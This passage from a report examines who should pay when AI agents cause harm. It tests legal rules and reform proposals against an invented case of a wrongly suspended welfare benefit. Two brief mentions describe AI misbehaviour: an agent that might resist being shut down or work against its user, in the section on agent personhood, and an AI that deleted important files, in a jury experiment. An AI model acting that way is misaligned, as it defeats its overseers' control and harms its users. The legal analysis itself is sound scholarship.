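A case from Singapore shows why courts may struggle with agents that choose their own steps. In 2017 a fault on the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine caused trading programs to agree on a price about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2, the firm that had profited, sued. In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal asked what B2C2's programmer had known when writing the program, because the program could only do what he had written. He had not known that such a mistake would occur, so the contracts stood. With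 an AI agent, nobody writes the terms of its trades in advance, so a court would have to look elsewhere for the relevant knowledge.

A user's permission also has limits. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose agent can shop in a customer's Amazon account. In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily barred the agent from customers' accounts, finding it likely that Perplexity needed Amazon's authorisation as well as the customer's. An appeals court soon put the order on hold. The dispute concerns access to a website rather than who pays for an agent's mistakes, but it matters to anyone who assumes that an agent may access whatever its user can.

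### Compensation for the person harmed

The AI Act lets regulators fine companies but does not entitle anyone to compensation. In the invented case, the agency will normally owe the claimant the missed payment under benefits law, because she was entitled to it. It is less clear who pays for the losses that followed, such as a bank charge or the cost of moving after an eviction.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. It covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states must put it into national law by that date. If a state is late, claimants generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company.

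A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that people do not use professionally. It does not cover purely financial loss, which is most of the harm a wrongly suspended benefit causes, so the claimant in the invented case could not use it to recover the bank charge. If the suspension had made her ill with depression, she might have a claim against the software company, and compensation could include earnings lost through the illness.

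The same limit affects businesses. Nannini and colleagues describe a type of agent that reads invoices, checks them against purchase orders and triggers payments. If such an agent pays €50,000 to a fraudster, the company that owns it cannot claim under the directive, both because the loss is purely financial and because only natural persons can claim. The company has to rely on its contract with the provider, which may well cap the provider's liability.

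Data suppliers are a borderline case under the directive. It does not treat information as a product, so a wrong wage figure is not a defective product. But it covers digital services that a product needs to work, such as live traffic data for a satnav. A live payroll feed for a benefit agent seems similar, and courts will have to decide whether the fault was in the service or only in the information it carried.

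The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who have to prove fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault caused the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

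Claims based on fault therefore depend on national law, which varies widely. French law allows claims for any kind of damage caused by someone's fault. Germany's main provision protects specific interests such as health and property, so a claim for purely financial loss usually needs another legal basis. But the German state can be liable for financial loss if a public official breaches a duty owed to the claimant. A claimant in either country might recover the bank charge from the agency, but would have to show that someone at the agency was at fault, which is difficult if the caseworker did everything the rules required.

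The right to compensation under the GDPR is the same throughout the EU. Anyone who suffers damage, including purely financial loss, because an organisation broke the regulation can claim compensation from that organisation. A controller avoids liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage. If several controllers or processors are responsible, the claimant can demand the full amount from any of them, and whoever pays can then recover the others' shares.

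This is probably the claimant's best claim for the bank charge, but it could fail. The GDPR requires reasonable steps to keep data accurate, so an incorrect record does not automatically breach it. If the payroll body has a good matching rule that fails once in a million records, it may have done enough. The agency is easier to criticise, because it had a bank feed that contradicted the payroll record and did not compare the two.

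### Singapore's voluntary allocation

EU law mostly assigns duties to whole organisations, so it rarely determines who inside an agency should have compared the records. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which its Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, goes further. It advises organisations to limit an agent's risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls and help users act responsibly.

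The framework gives different tasks to leaders, product teams, security staff and users within the organisation. Leaders decide what the agent may be used for, product teams design, test and monitor it, and users follow the rules for using it. The organisation should use contracts to settle responsibilities with outside companies, such as model developers and tool suppliers.

The head of payments at the invented agency would decide that the agent may propose suspensions but not carry them out. A product team would test how the agent handles incorrect payroll records, and caseworkers would know when to phone a claimant. The agency would ask the vendor to disclose the score's sources before signing a contract.

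The framework is not binding, so no regulator can fine an organisation for ignoring it and no claimant can sue under it. It also assumes that the organisation can negotiate, but a small agency buying a standard product often cannot. Its main advantage, which any agency could copy, is that it makes somebody responsible for a task before anything goes wrong.

### Who owes what in the invented case

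The table lists the main duties under EU law once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply. "Nobody" marks tasks that would have prevented or repaired the harm but that no law clearly assigns to anyone.

| Party | Main duties | Answers to | Where the duties stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Document the model and inform companies that build on it | European Commission | Testing the model for benefit checks |
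| Software company | Reduce the agent's risks, make it resilient to bad data, write instructions | Market surveillance authority | How the agency staffs its reviews |
| Agency | Monitor the agent, inform claimants, take reasonable steps to keep data accurate | Both authorities and the courts | Records it does not control, under the AI Act |
| Score vendor | Use accurate data and, if the score is high-risk, meet a provider's duties | Both authorities | How the agent combines the score with other evidence |
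| Payroll body | Take reasonable steps to keep wages accurate and pass on corrections | Data protection authority | What others do with the wages |
| Caseworker | Review proposals as the agency instructs | The agency | The time limit and the missing records |
| Nobody | Compare the payroll and bank feeds before a payment stops | | |
| Nobody | Warn the agency that the score and the wages share a source | | |
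| Nobody | Trace the error through every organisation's records and tell the claimant where it began | | |
| Nobody | Cover the claimant's bank charge if no one broke a rule | | |

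## Ways to divide the loss, tried on one case

If every organisation in the invented case followed the rules, the law may leave the claimant to pay the bank charge herself. Scholars, insurers and legislators have proposed several ways to change this. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) explains that liability is meant both to compensate people harmed by AI agents and to give the companies that build and run agents a reason to be careful. A rule can achieve one of these purposes without achieving the other.

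### What prevention costs

The case and the figures in this section are invented. Suppose the agency handles 100,000 cases a year and wrongly suspends 50 payments. Each wrongful suspension costs €12,000, counting debts, evictions and illness as well as the missed benefit, so the yearly loss is €600,000. Three organisations could reduce this loss.

| Measure taken alone | Who can take it | Cost | Share prevented | Loss avoided | Net result |
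|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better identity matching | Payroll body | €200,000 | 80% | €480,000 | €280,000 gain |
| A flag when the score and the wages share a source | Score vendor | €50,000 | 30% | €180,000 | €130,000 gain |
| More time for caseworkers | Agency | €400,000 | 60% | €360,000 | €40,000 loss |

The payroll body has the best measure, although the agency, not the payroll body, decides on benefits. The agency's measure costs more than it saves unless a wrongful suspension causes more than about €13,300 of harm.

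Combining the measures does not help if each one prevents its usual share of the errors that remain. Better matching leaves €120,000 of losses. Adding the flag would prevent another €36,000 but cost €50,000, so the net gain would fall from €280,000 to €266,000. All three measures together would produce a net loss of €83,600. The flag is worth adding only if it catches more than 42% of the errors that better matching misses, which is possible if the two measures catch different kinds of mistakes.

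### The agency pays regardless of fault

Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament, proposes strict liability for high-risk systems, meaning liability without proof of fault. A single "operator", whoever controls the system and benefits economically from it, would pay. In the invented case, this is the agency. The operator could then recover money from others who contributed to the harm, and cover the rest through insurance and prices.

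The best argument for this is that some harm will happen however careful everyone is, and the injured person should not have to bear it. Working out which of several parties caused the harm can also cost more than the harm did. According to *Acting with AI* (2026), the law professor David Vladeck goes further and argues that strict liability may be the only stable solution, because advanced AI fits so badly into the usual legal relationship between an agent and the person it acts for.

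The claimant does well under this rule, because she only has to show that the suspension was wrong and what it cost her. The rule is less certain to prevent such errors. The agency owes €600,000 a year, but giving caseworkers more time costs more than it saves, so the agency would rather keep paying compensation.

To reach the best result, the agency has to pay the payroll body to improve its matching. Any price between €200,000 and €480,000 leaves both better off, though the upper limit falls to €350,000 if the agency can get the vendor's flag for €50,000 instead. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that parties will strike such deals if bargaining is easy enough. But the payroll body may have no legal power to accept the money. And if ten smaller agencies used the feed and split the losses equally, each would save only €48,000 from better matching, so none would pay for it alone.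 An agency that cannot bargain with the payroll body will probably buy the flag from the vendor and settle for a gain of €130,000.

Strict liability also encourages the agency to look for measures that are not in the table. At €30 an hour, the €400,000 would pay for about eight more minutes on every case. Adding ten minutes only when the payroll and bank feeds disagree, in one case out of ten, would cost €50,000. If this prevented half of the wrongful suspensions, the gain would be €250,000 before the cost of the software, nearly as much as from better matching.

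A rule based on fault gives the agency less reason to find this out. Under a test that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, someone is careless if they fail to take a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. A court that knew only about the €400,000 measure would excuse the agency.

### The agency pays as an employer does

An employer is generally liable for wrongs its staff commit at work, even if it chose and supervised them well. The legal scholars Anat Lior and Mihailis Diamantis have explored similar rules for AI. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical reason for such rules. If a company is liable for an employee's mistakes but not for an AI agent's, it has an incentive to replace the employee with an agent.

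Unlike strict liability, this rule applies only if the "employee" did something wrong. A court could ask whether a careful human clerk would have proposed the suspension. In the invented case, the bank feed showed no wages from the supposed employer, so a careful clerk would probably have phoned the claimant first, and the claimant would win. She would get nothing if the agency had no bank feed, because a careful clerk might then have made the same mistake.

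The traditional test is also hard to apply to AI agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains that the test depends on whether the employer controls how the work is done, and *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that an AI system's flexibility obscures who has this control. Kolt quotes Matthew Oliver's warning that operators could avoid liability under this test by failing to control their agents. A legislature could prevent this by making liability depend on who put the agent to work.

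For the wrongs it covers, the rule gives the agency the same reason to bargain with the payroll body as strict liability does.

### The provider pays for a defective product

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that Catherine Sharkey and others would hold developers liable for defective design, in the hope that this will lead to safer products. Justice Roger Traynor made an older argument in a 1944 California case about an exploding bottle, reasoning that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among its customers. The argument for holding the developer liable is strongest where many agencies use the same agent, because the developer can correct a design flaw once for all of them.

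In the invented case, however, the software company cannot correct the payroll records. It could refuse to let its agent count a fraud score as separate evidence unless the vendor discloses the score's sources. That might produce the flag but not better matching. The claimant would also have to prove that an agent misled by a wrong record is defective. The company would reply that the record was to blame and that a caseworker approved the suspension.

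Bertolini doubts that product liability has achieved much in Europe. He finds no evidence that it made manufacturers invest more in safety, and notes that few people sued under the original 1985 directive and even fewer won. *Acting with AI* would apply product liability only where an AI system works as a limited tool, not where the harm comes from its wider power to plan.

### Each party pays according to its control

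Kolt suggests dividing liability by each party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to repair it. A court would consider who had the results of safety tests, who could change the agent, and who had the money and expertise to do so. A company could then not escape liability by saying that the agent acted autonomously. Colorado's law of May 2026 already contains a related rule. Nguyen and colleagues describe it as making developers and deployers share liability for certain discriminatory decisions according to their relative fault.

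Suppose a court divides the €600,000 in proportion to the share of errors each party could have prevented, which is 80% for the payroll body, 60% for the agency and 30% for the vendor. These add up to 170%, so they bear about 47%, 35% and 18% of the loss. The payroll body owes €282,000. Better matching would cost it €200,000 and save it 80% of what it owes, or €226,000, so it improves its matching without any bargaining.

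This result is fragile because the payroll body acts only if it bears more than five-twelfths of the loss, or about 42%. If the court divided the loss equally, the payroll body would owe €200,000 and save only €160,000 from better matching, so it would do nothing. The vendor would save €60,000 by adding a flag that costs €50,000, so the court would get the second-best measure.

A safer version puts the whole loss on the party that can prevent it most cheaply, whom the legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the cheapest cost avoider. Bertolini (2020), in an earlier study also called *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, similarly chose the party best able to control and manage the risk. But the answer depends on whether a court describes the risk as a wrong match, which the payroll body can best prevent, or as a wrong match stopping someone's payment, which the agency can best prevent.

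Control is hard to measure because a court would need something like the table of costs, which nobody has in practice. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a party's causal contribution cannot be observed directly, though it may be possible to estimate it from logs and from reruns with one component changed.

The claimant may not know which source was wrong. If only one claimant in five traces the error to the payroll body and sues, the payroll body expects to pay at most €120,000. Better matching would save it €96,000, which is less than the matching would cost, so it does nothing. *Acting with AI* proposes dividing liability according to how people and AI worked together, but concedes that strict liability compensates victims better when evidence of how they worked together is unavailable.

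If the agency has to pay first, the task of tracing the error shifts from the claimant to the agency, which is fairer because the agency has the logs and the lawyers. But the payroll body still needs to expect to reimburse at least five-twelfths of the losses, so the agency also needs access to the payroll body's records.

Agency law expects more care from specialists, and a similar rule for AI would hold an agent designed for benefit checks to a higher standard than a general assistant. Kolt warns that large developers might then avoid specialised agents and leave them to smaller companies that make less reliable ones.

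### Everyone is jointly liable

Joint and several liability would apply the GDPR's rule on compensation more widely, so the claimant could demand the full amount from any responsible party. This protects her if one of them cannot pay. If the vendor owes 18% and goes bankrupt, she would lose €2,160 of her €12,000 if she had to collect each share separately. Under joint liability, the other parties would have to cover that amount.

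In 2020, the European Parliament recommended joint liability when an AI system has several operators. Nguyen and colleagues propose it for anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI, partly because of an experiment with 199 Americans acting as jurors. Each read two stories, such as one in which an AI system deleted important files, and divided the fault among the victim, deployer, user and AI system. Of these participants, 36% gave the AI system some of the fault in at least one story.

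The participants then learned that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, and divided the fault again. In 73% of the responses that had blamed the AI system, some of its share moved to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. Part of this shift is arithmetic, because removing one party raises everyone else's percentage. After Nguyen and colleagues adjusted for that, blame still moved to the victim or user in 27% of the responses. One participant raised the victim's share from 10% to 25%. On a €12,000 loss, that would cut the victim's compensation from €10,800 to €9,000 in many US states.

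The participants were online volunteers who read short descriptions, in which the victim often had some part in what happened. The benefit claimant did nothing wrong, so jurors would have less reason to blame her. But the caseworker's position is similar to the user's, so jurors could shift some of the agent's blame to the caseworker. Joint liability does not correct a finding against the victim, and if it covers users, it could make a caseworker liable for the whole loss, though a law could exempt employees.

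In the benefit case, the agency can always pay, so joint liability adds little for the claimant. Whether the payroll body improves its matching depends on how the organisations divide the loss afterwards, and to divide it they must again measure how much control each one had.

### Insurance or a fund pays

A fund could pay every victim without deciding who was responsible. New Zealand has compensated people for accidental injuries in roughly this way since 1974. In the invented case, a levy of €6 on each of the 100,000 cases would cover the losses. The claimant would only need to prove the wrongful suspension and her loss, not that the caseworker was to blame. But a flat levy gives no one a reason to prevent wrongful suspensions, so the payroll body would have to pay more when it makes more mistakes.

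*The Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that whoever creates or operates an agent should at first pay for the harm it does. Later, more of the cost would pass to deposits that agents post as security and to insurers, which would pay victims and recover the money from those liable.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case for insurers, although its lead author works for a company that sells AI insurance. Insurers could test agents before covering them and charge less for safer ones, as they did with fire and electrical hazards. The lower prices would reward prevention without anyone having to sue. Trout and colleagues think cover worth billions is possible by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards.

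For now, insurers are also moving in the opposite direction. Trout and colleagues find that most agent risk falls under ordinary policies that do not mention AI, so insurers have not priced it, and some have begun to exclude it. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are spreading through American general liability and professional policies. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) counts 2,369 in-force exclusion records for generative AI.

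*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists specialised insurance policies with limits of $25 million and $50 million, and one for small businesses that Munich Re's subsidiary HSB launched in March 2026. The benefit agency's usual losses would easily fit within either limit.

Insurers worry more about many claims at once. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. If a faulty model update led to 5,000 wrongful suspensions in a month, the loss would be €60 million. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that exclusions and limits leave the economy largely uninsured against catastrophic AI risks. A government could cover the largest losses, as some do for terrorism, but taxpayers would then bear part of the cost.

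### The agent itself pays

An AI agent could pay compensation only if the law made it a legal person, as companies are, and someone gave it money. The European Parliament raised the idea of "electronic persons" for advanced robots in 2017, but said in 2020 that AI systems have no legal personality.

The best recent version is in *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes limited-liability companies for AI agents, called A-corps. Victims would have an identifiable party to sue. Existing law would still make the owners liable in many cases where a person could have prevented the harm. According to the paper, making owners pay has no deterrent effect when preventing the harm was impracticable.

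Most authors reject legal personhood for agents, partly because it could let the people behind them avoid responsibility. Kolt adds that penalties do not deter an agent that does not care about money or freedom. Developers could try to make agents care, but an agent that valued its own money might work against its user, and one that valued its freedom might resist being shut down.

In the benefit case, suppose the agency puts its agent in a company with €100,000 of capital. The 50 claimants would get €2,000 each instead of €12,000. The agency would save nothing by paying for better matching, because the losses would fall only to €120,000, which is still more than the company has. *How to Count AIs* allows for more liability on owners if experience shows a need. Compulsory insurance would also help, but the insurer would then pay, and the agent's legal personality would add little for the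 claimant.

### How the proposals compare

| Who pays | Is the claimant paid? | Will the payroll body improve its matching? | What does the claimant have to prove? | Is the caseworker exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency, regardless of fault | Yes | If the agency can bargain with it or recover from it | The wrongful suspension and her loss | Little |
| Agency, as an employer | Usually | As above | Also that a careful clerk would have acted differently | Little |
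| Software company, for a defect | Only if she proves the defect | Unlikely | A defect that caused her loss | Yes, as the company's excuse |
| Each party, by control | In parts, if all can pay | If it bears enough of the loss | Who could have prevented the harm | Yes, if a court thinks the caseworker had control |
| Everyone jointly | Yes, if one party can pay | Depends on how they divide the loss | In Nguyen's version, that one party was careless | Yes, unless the law exempts employees |
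| Insurer or fund | Yes, up to any limit | If its own payments depend on its errors | For a fund, the wrongful suspension and her loss | Least |
| The agent | Up to its capital | Unlikely | Depends on the rule | Possibly, if the capital runs out |

In the benefit case, it is probably best for the agency to pay the claimant first, regardless of fault, and then have a right to recover the money from the payroll body. The claimant gets her money without having to trace the error, and the payroll body has a reason to prevent further errors. Insurance can help the agency pay, but it should not replace the right to recover.

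### When strict liability stops a useful system

Discouraging organisations from using AI is not always bad, though it is a common objection to strict liability. If the invented agent saves the agency €500,000 a year and does €600,000 of harm, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

The objection is stronger when other people receive the benefits. Suppose the agent also gets correct payments to people sooner, which is worth €300,000 to them. The agent now does more good than harm, but the agency might still drop it because the agency pays for all of the harm and receives only part of the benefit.

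A rule that applies only to AI could also encourage the agency to choose a worse alternative. Caseworkers without the agent might wrongly suspend 80 payments a year instead of 50. If the agency had to compensate people for caseworkers' mistakes only when someone was careless, going back to manual checks could save it money while harming 30 more people a year. The agency should therefore pay for wrongful suspensions whether or not it used an AI agent.

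Small companies are harder to protect. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that joint liability could slow them down, but think that better incentives justify the slowdown, a view their experiment does not test.

### When contracts move the loss

Contracts can override any of these rules. The software company could limit what it owes the agency to one year's fee, or the agency could require the company to cover every claim. Nguyen and colleagues would leave the division of losses between developers and deployers to contracts, since both are usually companies that can negotiate. This works better between two large companies than between a large one and a small one.

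Suppose the vendor promises to cover all of the agency's losses but has only €100,000. The flag would reduce the yearly losses from €600,000 to €420,000. Either amount would bankrupt the vendor, so it has no reason to spend €50,000 on the flag. The agency, expecting the vendor to pay, may have stopped looking for ways to prevent the losses. A law could limit such promises to what the weaker party can afford or insure, and leave the remaining losses with the agency.

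The law should also stop the agency from passing the loss to its caseworkers, as the law in many countries already does to some extent. At €30 an hour, a caseworker would have to work 400 hours to pay for one wrongful suspension.
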